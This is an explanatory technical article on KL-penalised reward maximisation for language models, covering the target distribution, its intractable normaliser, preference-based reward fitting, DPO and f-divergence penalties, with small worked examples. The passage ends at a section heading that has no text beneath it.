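# Maximising reward with a KL penalty when the target distribution's normaliser is unknown

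## What is being maximised, and what is the unknown normaliser?

KL-regularised reward maximisation adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that its responses earn a higher score, called the reward, while a penalty limits how far it drifts from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The exact optimum is a particular distribution over responses, called the target distribution. Its formula is short, but nobody can evaluate it in full because it divides by the normaliser, a sum over every response the model could give.

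A language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it builds a response y out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore treat the model as a distribution over complete texts. In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the model being trained, and the action is the entire response.

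The reward r(x, y) is a number that is higher for better responses. It often comes from a second model fitted to human judgements about which of two texts is better. For mathematics and code, it often comes from a check on the final answer instead.

If the only objective is to maximise expected reward and one response scores highest, the best policy gives that response probability one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They cite reports of models losing fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when a person wants only the best translation, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is frequently a poor one.

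### Entropy and the two directions of KL

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a policy, it is the average of −log policy(y | x) over the policy's responses, using natural logarithms. It is zero when one response is certain, as in a collapsed policy. With k possible responses, its maximum is log k, when all are equally likely.

The KL divergence compares two distributions p and q over the same responses:

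KL(p || q) = the average, over y drawn from p, of log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence from p to q is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. (The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(q/p) under p is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, and that average is at most one.) When q is uniform over k responses, the divergence equals log k minus the entropy of p, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, so maximising entropy is the same as minimising the divergence from the uniform distribution.

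The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The reverse KL, KL(policy || other), is an average over the policy's samples. It is infinite if the policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the other distribution, but responses that the policy never produces add nothing to it. The forward KL, KL(other || policy), is an average over the other distribution's samples, and it is infinite if that distribution can produce a response that the policy can't. Ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate a stored set of texts, minimises a forward KL.

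Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, explain that minimising the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the model during training. For the forward KL, one can draw samples from the target distribution once, store them and train on them later, provided one can sample from it.

### The objective and its maximiser

For a single prompt, the objective is

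J(policy) = E[r(x, y)] − beta KL(policy || reference)

where E is an average over the policy's responses and the reference policy is a fixed model, usually the one from which training started. Training averages J over many prompts, but for a policy free to take any shape each prompt is a separate problem. The coefficient beta, a positive number, sets how much extra reward a given departure from the reference policy must bring to be worth making.

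In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov describes a related control problem that helps explain the KL penalty. A controller can change the usual behaviour of a random process, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty for each outcome is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so it is negative for outcomes that have become rarer. The KL divergence is the average penalty under the new probabilities.

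To find the best policy for a fixed x, one maximises J over all sets of probabilities that add to one. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of each y equal to a common constant (a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces the sum) gives

r(x, y) − beta log( policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ) − beta = constant

The constant is the same for every response. The log-ratio at the optimum is therefore r(x, y)/beta minus something that does not depend on y. Exponentiating, and choosing that something so that the probabilities add to one, yields the target distribution:

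target(y | x) = reference(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/beta ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum, over every possible response y′, of reference(y′ | x) exp( r(x, y′)/beta )

The normaliser Z(x), or partition function, is the average of exp(r/beta) over responses from the reference policy. A response with probability zero under the reference policy keeps probability zero under the target, since any policy that gave it positive probability would incur an infinite penalty. The formula requires Z(x) to be finite, and Dymetman notes that it always is when there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper bound. Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior.

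Calculus shows where the formula comes from, but a short piece of algebra proves more. Taking the logarithm of the target and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = beta log( target(y | x) / reference(y | x) ) + beta log Z(x)

Substitute this for the reward in J. The reference policy's probabilities cancel, and what remains is

J(policy) = beta log Z(x) − beta KL(policy || target)

This holds for every policy with a finite penalty and a finite expected reward. Since a KL divergence is never negative, J cannot exceed beta log Z(x), and only the target attains that value. Dymetman derives the result from the non-negativity of KL alone, as a special case of an identity for exponential families (the class of distributions with this exponential form). Korbak and colleagues relate J to the divergence with a proportionality sign, which is slightly loose because beta log Z(x) is an added constant.

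The penalty inside J measures distance from the reference policy, where training begins, whereas the divergence in the identity measures distance from the target, where training would end if it succeeded completely. A neural network may be unable to represent the target exactly. In that case, the network that maximises J is the one closest to the target in reverse KL among those the architecture allows.

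The identity also explains why training can proceed when the normaliser is unknown. Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, but not on the policy being trained. An increase in J is therefore a decrease in beta times the distance to the target, whatever the value of Z(x). But calculating the remaining distance from J requires log Z(x). If J equals 0.7 and log Z(x) is unknown, the policy could be almost at the target or far from it.

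### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and beta is 1. The normaliser is then a sum of three terms.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | Z = 2.793 | 1.000 |

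The logarithm of Z is 1.027, so no policy can score higher than that. The reference policy itself has an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 and pays no penalty, which makes J equal to 0.7. Its divergence from the target, computed directly from the table, is 0.327. The two numbers add to 1.027, as the identity requires. They do so for other policies too, up to rounding:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL to reference | J | KL to target |
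|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| One third on each response | 1.000 | 0.070 | 0.930 | 0.097 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| Target | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |

Always answering C earns the highest reward of the four policies but the lowest J, lower even than that of the untrained model. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.637, but the forward KL is infinite because the target sometimes produces A and B, which this policy never does.

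The target approaches the collapsed policy as beta shrinks towards zero and the reference policy as beta grows. C's target probability is 0.80 when beta is 0.5 but only 0.26 when beta is 5, close to the reference policy's 0.2.

### Why nobody can add up the real sum

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible responses of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A machine that added 10^18 terms a second would add about 3 × 10^35 in ten billion years. Each term also requires running the reward model on a complete response.

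Nearly all of these responses are gibberish with negligible probability under the reference policy. Unlikely responses can't all be ignored, though, because the factor exp(r/beta) can make one contribute a large share of Z. In the example, C is the least likely response under the reference policy but contributes more than half of Z.

The language model's own probabilities also add to one over all 10^470 responses, but they can be computed because the model normalises one token at a time. A 100-token response takes 100 sums of 50,000 terms, or five million terms in all. The target's next-token probabilities are harder to compute because they depend on the reward still to come, averaged in the right way over every possible ending. Tomihari and Sato work this out for a special case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability of the response. The target is then the model's distribution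 raised to the power 1 + 1/beta and renormalised. Applying the same power to each token separately takes little computation, but it produces a different distribution, which gives too much weight to tokens whose possible continuations are widely spread.

### Where the objective comes from

The formula predates its use on language models, and in its first applications the sum could sometimes be computed. The survey *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) traces the approach, called KL control, to work by Todorov and Kappen. Control theorists usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and they use a system's uncontrolled behaviour in place of a reference policy. Todorov considered a process that moves between states at random, and let a controller change the transition probabilities with a penalty equal to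 the KL divergence. The best transition probabilities are the uncontrolled ones, multiplied by an exponential of the value of the next state and divided by a normaliser.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the idea to whole trajectories, which are closely analogous to whole responses. Their optimal cost is −log Z, the counterpart of the maximum of J. They could compute Z by working backwards from the last time step, because the cost was a sum over steps and each state depended only on the one before. This generally doesn't work for text, because a language model's next token can depend on everything before it and a reward model scores the finished response. Even in control, their exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for a puzzle in which a planner stacks four blocks on six locations within 11 time steps, and they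 used approximations for larger instances.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) derived the same exponential form while trying to predict the decisions of people and machines from observed behaviour. They looked for the policy with the highest entropy that still matched the observations. In their solution, log Z is a softened maximum over the available actions, and replacing it with an ordinary maximum recovers the standard algorithm for optimal control. Levine (2018) combined these approaches in one framework in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. He introduces an artificial yes-or-no variable for whether each step is optimal, gives "yes" a probability of exp(reward), and infers which trajectories are likely given that every step is optimal. If the prior over actions is uniform and each action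 has only one possible outcome, as when appending a token to a text, the probability of each possible trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

Korbak and colleagues credit Jaques and colleagues with early uses of the objective for language models, under the name conservative fine-tuning, in 2017. It later became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model fitted to human comparisons supplies r. Dymetman thinks language-model researchers largely rediscovered the older results independently, though that cannot be true of all of them, since the 2017 paper by Jaques and colleagues has "KL-control" in its title.

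## How can a reward stand in for a target density that nobody can write down?

To reduce KL(policy || target), training needs the target's log-probability for each response the policy produces. A reward can supply this, up to a constant, in two situations. In the first, developers start with a reward and define the target as reference × exp(r/beta) / Z. In the second, they assume an ideal language model exists whose probabilities nobody knows, and they fit a reward to human choices to recover those probabilities. The algebra is similar, but the same reward can lead to different targets.

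### When the reward defines the target

In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, the reference policy is the prior, and the factor exp(r/beta) measures how strongly the evidence supports each response. The evidence is the supposition that the response is optimal according to the reward, which Levine's framework represents with a yes-or-no variable.

If the reward never exceeds r_max, we can sample from the target by filtering responses from the reference policy. We draw a response, keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/beta), and otherwise discard it and draw again. The responses we keep follow the target exactly, so the target is the reference policy conditioned on the evidence that a response passed the filter. In the earlier example with three responses, where beta is 1 and the maximum reward is 2, the filter keeps A 13.5% of the time, B 36.8% of the time and C always. A thousand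 draws would leave about 68 As, 110 Bs and 200 Cs, in the target's proportions of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

Beta sets the strength of the evidence. Halving beta squares the factor exp(r/beta), which has the same effect as observing the evidence twice. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how strong the evidence should be, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives limited guidance on settings like beta.

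"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the main advantage of the Bayesian reading is that it separates choosing a target from approximating it. A target may misrepresent what people want even if training reaches it, and a good target is of little use if training stops far from it. The separation also lets developers keep the target and change the method. Reinforcement learning reduces the reverse KL, other training methods reduce the forward KL, and filtering needs no training.

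Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They point out that maximising reward without a divergence leads to collapse, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of the KL-regularised objective. They therefore attribute that objective's success to distribution matching. Korbak's 2024 thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, which he shows is strictly more general. This explains the purpose of the KL penalty once a reward is given. It doesn't establish that the resulting posterior is the right target, and the 2022 paper describes exponentiating the reward as the standard choice among several.

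### When preferences reveal the target

*Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025) begins with the target instead. It assumes that an ideal language model exists and that human choices carry information about its probabilities. For two responses a and b to the same prompt x, the assumption is

P(a preferred to b | x) = target(a | x)^gamma / ( target(a | x)^gamma + target(b | x)^gamma )

where gamma is a positive number. If the ideal model is nine times as likely to produce a as b, people choose a 90% of the time when gamma is 1, but only 75% of the time when gamma is 0.5. As gamma approaches zero, choices become coin tosses. In practice gamma is a setting that the developer chooses, typically between 0 and 1.

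Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by target(a | x)^gamma gives

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ( gamma log target(a | x) − gamma log target(b | x) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which the probability of preferring a is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). The two expressions agree for every pair if

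r(x, y) = gamma log target(y | x) + c(x)

where c(x) may differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry reward is therefore a stretched and shifted copy of the unknown log density.

The next step is to estimate the reward. The data consist of prompts, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Training adjusts a neural network r̂ to minimise the average of the logistic loss:

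−log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

For one pair, the loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. With enough data, the average loss is lowest when the predicted choice frequencies match the real ones. If people choose a over b 75% of the time, the average loss is lowest when a's reward is log 3 (about 1.1) higher than b's, and a larger gap raises it. *Alignment as Distribution Learning* notes that a small network on top of a frozen language model is usually enough, and recommends regularisation or early stopping to limit overfitting.

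Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) had earlier interpreted reward fitting in the same way, with gamma equal to 1, in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They prove that the best possible reward is the logarithm of the annotator's "implicit preference distribution" plus a constant, provided that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data. Two logistic functions are equal only if the differences inside them are equal, so r̂(a) − r̂(b) must equal log target(a) − log target(b). Rearranging shows that r̂ − log target has the same value at a and at b, and since this holds for all pairs, that value is a constant.

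One simulation used a hidden distribution with two humps on the interval from −10 to 10. It drew 32,768 pairs of points uniformly and generated choices between them using the assumed rule. A small network trained on the choices alone recovered both humps. This confirms the mathematics under favourable conditions, with one dimension, abundant data, and a simulated annotator that follows the rule.

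Dividing the fitted reward by gamma gives a substitute for the log density. The corresponding plug-in model is

plug-in(y | x) = exp( r̂(x, y)/gamma ) / Z_plug(x)

where Z_plug(x) adds exp(r̂/gamma) over every response. The reference policy doesn't appear in this formula, so Z_plug is a different sum from the Z of the posterior. Neither is practical to compute.

One run of the reward network scores a response as r̂/gamma, which is its log-probability under the plug-in model up to an unknown constant. The difference between two responses' scores estimates the log ratio of their probabilities under the target. But sampling from the model is as hard as sampling from the posterior, because each token's probability again depends on the rewards of every possible ending.

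The unknown normaliser Z_plug affects the choice of divergence. Minimising the forward KL, KL(plug-in || policy), requires samples from the plug-in model. *Alignment as Distribution Learning* considers reweighting the policy's own samples instead, but the weights, plug-in(y | x)/policy(y | x), contain Z_plug. Minimising the reverse KL requires only the policy's samples and the score r̂/gamma, because log Z_plug is the same for every response. The resulting objective has an entropy term.

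### What comparisons can identify

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, so comparisons can't determine c(x). The plug-in model doesn't change either, because the added constant cancels when the model is normalised. But rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another.

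The exponent gamma is also unidentified, and this matters more. If people choose a over b 90% of the time, then the target makes a 9 times as likely as b when gamma is 1, 81 times when gamma is 0.5, and 3 times when gamma is 2. Raising the target to any positive power, renormalising it and dividing gamma by that power leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Identifying gamma therefore requires information other than more comparisons, such as the target's true odds for at least one pair.

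Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, face the same obstacle when they reconstruct an expert's beliefs about numerical quantities. They model the expert's choices as noisy, with a noise scale that corresponds to 1/gamma. They state that identifying the density exactly requires knowing both the type and the level of the noise, and they assume both are known.

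The three-response example shows how much the target depends on these assumptions. Suppose again that the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. People then prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. Each of the four targets below is consistent with those frequencies under its own assumption.

| Assumption about choices | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
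| They reveal the target, gamma = 2 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |
| They reveal the target, gamma = 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| They reveal the target, gamma = 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| They reveal the target's improvement on the reference policy, beta = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |

In the last row, choices depend on beta times the logarithm of target(y | x)/reference(y | x). Dumoulin and colleagues suggest this could hold if people judge only improvements relative to the reference policy, correcting for the fluency it already has. The resulting target is the Bayesian posterior. If people instead follow the rule with gamma equal to 1, their implicit distribution is the one in the second row. A developer who trains towards the posterior then obtains that distribution multiplied by the reference policy and renormalised. Dumoulin and colleagues conclude that whether training recovers the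 annotator's distribution depends as much on assumptions about how the annotator chooses as on the algorithm.

Imitating the preferred responses instead of using a reward would not generally recover the target distribution, because the winners' distribution depends on which responses competed. If A, B and C are equally likely to enter each comparison, the winners are 20% A, 33% B and 47% C, much flatter than the distribution in the second row. Mikkola and colleagues derive the exact relation between the target and winners' distributions for continuous quantities. When the candidates come from a uniform distribution, the slope of the target's log density is the slope of the winners' log density times a factor that varies from place to place, so no single correction works everywhere.

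The data's information about the reward also depends on which responses are compared. With a finite set of responses, a chain of comparisons is enough to determine the reward gap between its two ends, so the frequencies for A against B and for B against C determine the gap between A and C. If no chain connects two groups of responses, the data carry no information about the gap between the groups, and the fitted value depends on how the network generalises. In one language experiment, Dumoulin and colleagues used 32,768 comparisons on sequences of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, which allows about 10^224 sequences of the maximum length.

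*Alignment as Distribution Learning* defines the coverage coefficient as the smallest number C such that, for every candidate model, the average error over the target's responses is at most C times the average error over the data's responses. The error here is the squared error in the model's implied reward, after subtracting the average reward under the data distribution. If C is small, a reward that is accurate on the data is also accurate on the responses the target is likely to produce. C can be small even if the target produces responses that the data never contain, provided that the candidate rewards can't be wrong on those responses without also being wrong on the data.

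Dumoulin and colleagues ask why sparse comparisons work as well as they do. One hypothesis is that natural language occupies a small region of the space of sequences, and that the reference policy explores it efficiently. Another is that the comparisons are too few to recover the density but enough to steer a carefully regularised model in the right direction. If the second is correct, a successful chatbot is weak evidence that its reward approximates anybody's log density. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues raise a related doubt about Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward network. They argue that DPO's loss might have several minimisers, only one of which has the required linear relation to the true reward.

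### Do people prefer what an ideal model would say more often?

The assumption ties how good a response is to how often an ideal model would produce that exact string of tokens, but a better response isn't always a more probable one. Suppose someone asks whether 91 is prime. An ideal model might answer "No" half the time and otherwise give one of fifty equally good explanations, each with a probability of 1%. If gamma is 1, the assumption implies that people prefer "No" to any particular explanation 98% of the time, although they may well like the explanations better. Each explanation is rare only because there are many ways to word one.

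Length causes the same problem. A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so longer responses tend to be less probable. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated annotator. With gamma equal to 1, this annotator preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time. Real preference data lean slightly towards longer responses.

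They propose replacing gamma with one divided by the response's length, which reduced the figure to about 5%. For anyone who fits a separate reward, the log density is then the length multiplied by (r̂ − c(x)), so the unknown constant c(x) affects long responses more than short ones and no longer cancels. Dumoulin and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a language model directly, since its probabilities already add to one.

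A further objection is that annotators disagree. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people rating coffee at different temperatures, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. If the data don't record who made each choice, a model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person wants. The same failure appeared with text when they combined choices from one simulated annotator who preferred short sentences with choices from another who preferred long ones. The trained model produced medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator's own model did. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, training succeeded. Real annotators often disagree too. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects.

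*Alignment as Distribution Learning* defends its assumption partly by criticising the usual objective. Under that objective, a fixed beta keeps the policy tied to the reference policy however much data arrives, and a beta that shrinks towards zero as the data grow makes the policy collapse. An explicit target gives the policy something to converge to as the data grow. The paper also shows that any reward whose exponentials have a finite sum defines a language model through the plug-in formula, and that any language model defines a reward. As a description of choices, the new assumption is therefore hardly more restrictive than the Bradley–Terry model, which most developers already accept.

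That is a good answer to anyone who accepts Bradley–Terry but thinks the exponent formula requires much more to be true of the data. It doesn't answer the objections about wording and length, which concern whether a model should imitate the distribution behind people's choices. The paper's experiments don't settle this either. On a summarisation task with two model sizes and GPT-4 as the judge, each of the three methods the paper derives from the assumption had a win rate 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points higher than its standard counterpart. These results indicate that the methods are useful, but a method can produce better summaries even if its account of human choice is wrong.

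### Density ratios and yes-or-no constraints

If developers have examples of good responses, they can estimate the missing log density without any comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, consider a set of demonstrations written by human experts or a stronger model. The policy should match the demonstrators' distribution, but nobody can compute its probabilities. So they describe training a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D(x, y) that a response came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. With equal numbers of both, the best discriminator is

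D(x, y) = demonstrator(y | x) / ( demonstrator(y | x) + policy(y | x) )

and therefore

log D(x, y) − log(1 − D(x, y)) = log( demonstrator(y | x) / policy(y | x) )

Averaging the right-hand side over the policy's responses gives −KL(policy || demonstrator), so the discriminator's output can serve as a reward. Unlike a reward fitted to comparisons, this reward has no unknown constant or unidentified exponent, because both distributions already sum to one. But the ratio changes whenever the policy does, so the discriminator needs continual retraining, which Sun and van der Schaar consider unstable and computationally demanding for language models.

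The discriminator may also learn to recognise who wrote a response and ignore how good it is. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, a characteristic verb or format may be enough to identify them. Sun and van der Schaar therefore first fine-tune the initial model on the demonstrations, then train a fixed classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's responses from the initial model's. The two models have similar styles, so stylistic clues matter less. But a perfect classifier would only reproduce the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which anyone with access to both can compute exactly. The method is therefore useful only if the classifier can pick out responses better than the fine-tuned model's usual ones.

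In their tests, the classifier chose the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 judged the chosen responses better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary output 68% of the time on a harmlessness task and 93% of the time on a helpfulness task. It also compared the classifier's choices with those made by a reward fitted to preferences. On harmlessness, it preferred the classifier's choice in 42% of comparisons and the reward's in 23%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, it preferred the classifier's choice in 32% and the reward's in 38%. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

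In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki use preference data to estimate the ratio between the distributions of preferred and unpreferred outputs directly, without assuming Bradley–Terry or any other explicit model of choice. They object that if such a model is wrong, more data won't necessarily bring the result closer to people's true preferences.

When the requirement is a strict rule, such as never producing a curse word, a yes-or-no constraint can replace the graded reward. Korbak and colleagues describe this option, which they take from earlier work by Khalifa and colleagues. Let b(x, y) be 1 if the response obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The target is

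target(y | x) = reference(y | x) b(x, y) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the probability that the reference policy obeys the rule. We can estimate it by sampling responses from that policy and counting how many obey. If the rule forbids A in the three-response example, Z is 0.5, and the target gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4. The ratio of B to C is the same as under the reference policy, so the constraint removes bad responses without concentrating probability on one of the others. The constraint needs no beta or gamma, but it can't express a preference between two acceptable responses.

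When violations are rare, it is easy to sample from this target by drawing responses from the reference policy and discarding any that break the rule. Each usable response takes 1/Z draws on average, or about a million if the reference policy obeys the rule once in a million attempts. Training a policy with the reverse KL is also a problem, because the divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a forbidden response. Replacing that infinity with a large finite penalty makes training possible, but the new target still gives forbidden responses a small probability.

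## Why does the normaliser drop out of relative rewards, and when does it stay?

The normaliser Z(x) has a single value for each prompt, so it drops out of any calculation that depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare. It stays when a calculation requires the absolute probability of a response under the target, and sometimes when a calculation combines several prompts.

### Adding a constant to every reward

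Let c(x) be a number that may differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. Replacing r with r + c multiplies exp(r/beta) by exp(c/beta) for every response, so the sum grows by the same factor:

new Z(x) = exp( c(x)/beta ) Z(x)

The numerator of the target's formula also grows by that factor, so the target stays the same. In the three-response example, where beta is 1, adding 5 to every reward raises Z from 2.793 to 414.6. Response A contributes 74.2 to the new sum, so its probability is still 74.2/414.6 = 0.179.

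Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same target. If beta is fixed and the reference policy gives every response some probability, the target also determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This is because r = beta log(target/reference) + beta log Z(x), so two rewards with the same target can differ only in the last term.

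Exactly one of the rewards equivalent to a given reward has a normaliser of 1. Subtracting beta log Z(x) from any of the others produces it, and it equals beta times the target's log-ratio. In the example, subtracting 1.027 turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that writing a reward as beta times some language model's log-ratio loses no generality, because every reward is equivalent to one of that form.

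### Comparing two policies

The second cancellation follows from the earlier identity J(policy) = beta log Z(x) − beta KL(policy || target). Since log Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, the gradient of J is exactly −beta times the gradient of the divergence. For any two policies,

J(policy 1) − J(policy 2) = beta [ KL(policy 2 || target) − KL(policy 1 || target) ]

This holds even if the network can't represent the target. Suppose a model in the example must give A and B equal probabilities. Its best J is 1.013, with probabilities of 0.232, 0.232 and 0.536, and the remaining divergence is 0.014. Adding 5 to every reward wouldn't change the best policy, because the probabilities sum to one and every policy's expected reward therefore rises by exactly 5.

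A constant added to the reward can still make training harder. Training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that omitting the normalising term could make that estimate very noisy. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise without changing the optimum.

### Comparing two responses

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, subtracting one log-ratio under the target from the other gives

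log( target(a | x)/reference(a | x) ) − log( target(b | x)/reference(b | x) ) = ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )/beta

Each log-ratio on the left contains −log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. For C and A in the example, the log-ratios are log(0.529/0.2) = 0.973 and log(0.179/0.5) = −1.027. They differ by 2, which is the relative reward. Adding 5 to all rewards raises C's to 7 and A's to 5, so the difference is still 2. Halving beta would double the difference between the log-ratios to 4.

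This pair identity is the basis of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues extend the cancellation from pairs to rankings of several responses under the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of the remainder, and so on. At each step the probability of a choice is the exponential of its reward divided by a sum of such exponentials, so a constant added to every reward cancels.

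A policy that satisfies the identity for every pair must be the target. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, a method that trains a policy to match relative rewards, note that matching every difference fixes the policy's log-ratios up to a constant for each prompt. The requirement that probabilities add to one then fixes the constant. In the example, if A's log-ratio is s, then B's is s + 1 and C's is s + 2, and

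0.5 exp(s) + 0.3 exp(s + 1) + 0.2 exp(s + 2) = 1

The solution is s = −1.027, which is −log Z. A language model's probabilities always add to one, so a policy that matched every relative reward would have the right normaliser without anyone computing it. In practice, training uses only a tiny fraction of the pairs, and the argument doesn't cover responses outside them.

### One constraint, one multiplier

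The normaliser cancels in all three cases because it is the same for every response to a prompt. It comes from the constraint that the probabilities of all the prompt's responses add to one. Each prompt has one such constraint and therefore one Lagrange multiplier, λ(x), which equals beta log Z(x) − beta and is the "constant" in the earlier derivation of the target.

The same reasoning works for some other penalties. Let u be the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference policy's responses, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL, KL(reference || policy).

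Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, put a general f-divergence in place of the KL penalty. At the optimum,

r(x, y) − beta f′(u) − λ(x) + ν(y) = 0

where f′ is the slope of f. The new multiplier ν(y) enforces the rule that a probability can't be negative, and it is zero whenever the response has positive probability. If all responses do, subtracting the equation for b from the equation for a removes λ(x):

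r(x, a) − r(x, b) = beta f′(u_a) − beta f′(u_b)

Wang and colleagues prove that this holds if the reference policy gives every response positive probability, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at zero. For the divergences they use, f′(u) falls without limit as u approaches zero. When a response's probability is close enough to zero, lowering it further would therefore increase the penalty by more than it could increase the expected reward, so the optimal policy gives every response positive probability.

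| Penalty | f′(u) | f′ as u approaches 0 | Does λ(x) cancel in pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | minus infinity | Yes |
| Forward KL | −1/u | minus infinity | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | log( 2u/(1 + u) ) | minus infinity | Yes |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | −2 | Only while both responses keep positive probability |
| Total variation | −½ below u = 1, ½ above | −½ | f′ isn't invertible, so pairs can't recover the reward |

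With a forward KL penalty and beta equal to 1, the best policy in the three-response example has probabilities 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. The values of −1/u for C and A are −0.353 and −2.353, which again differ by 2.

The paper first presents a different formula, in which Z(x) multiplies u inside f′ and cancels only for the reverse KL. That formula can't be right for penalties in general, because with the forward KL, adding the same constant to every reward changes the policy it gives but not the true optimum.

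Under the chi-squared penalty, the identity can fail because the best policy gives some responses zero probability, not for the reason that formula suggests. If beta is 0.25 in the example, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64. The identity holds for B and C, whose rewards differ by 1. For A and C, the right-hand side is only 1.6, although the rewards differ by 2. The missing 0.4 is ν(A), which applies only to A and so doesn't cancel. Lowering A's reward to −100 wouldn't change the policy, so we can't tell from its probabilities how low A's reward is. When beta is 1, all three responses keep positive probability and the identity holds for every pair.

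This matters because later researchers have used the chi-squared divergence as a stronger penalty to limit over-optimisation, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports. Adding a reverse KL term makes the normaliser cancel for all pairs again, because the slope of the combined penalty falls without limit near zero.

The choice of penalty affects the trained model even when the normaliser cancels. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reverse KL gave an accuracy of 67.2% and the lowest entropy (12.25), while the forward KL gave an accuracy of 54.3% and the highest entropy (13.01). The Jensen–Shannon divergence came close to the reverse KL on both measures, and GPT-4 rated its responses better on a separate benchmark, so accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which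 penalty is best.

### Where the normaliser stays

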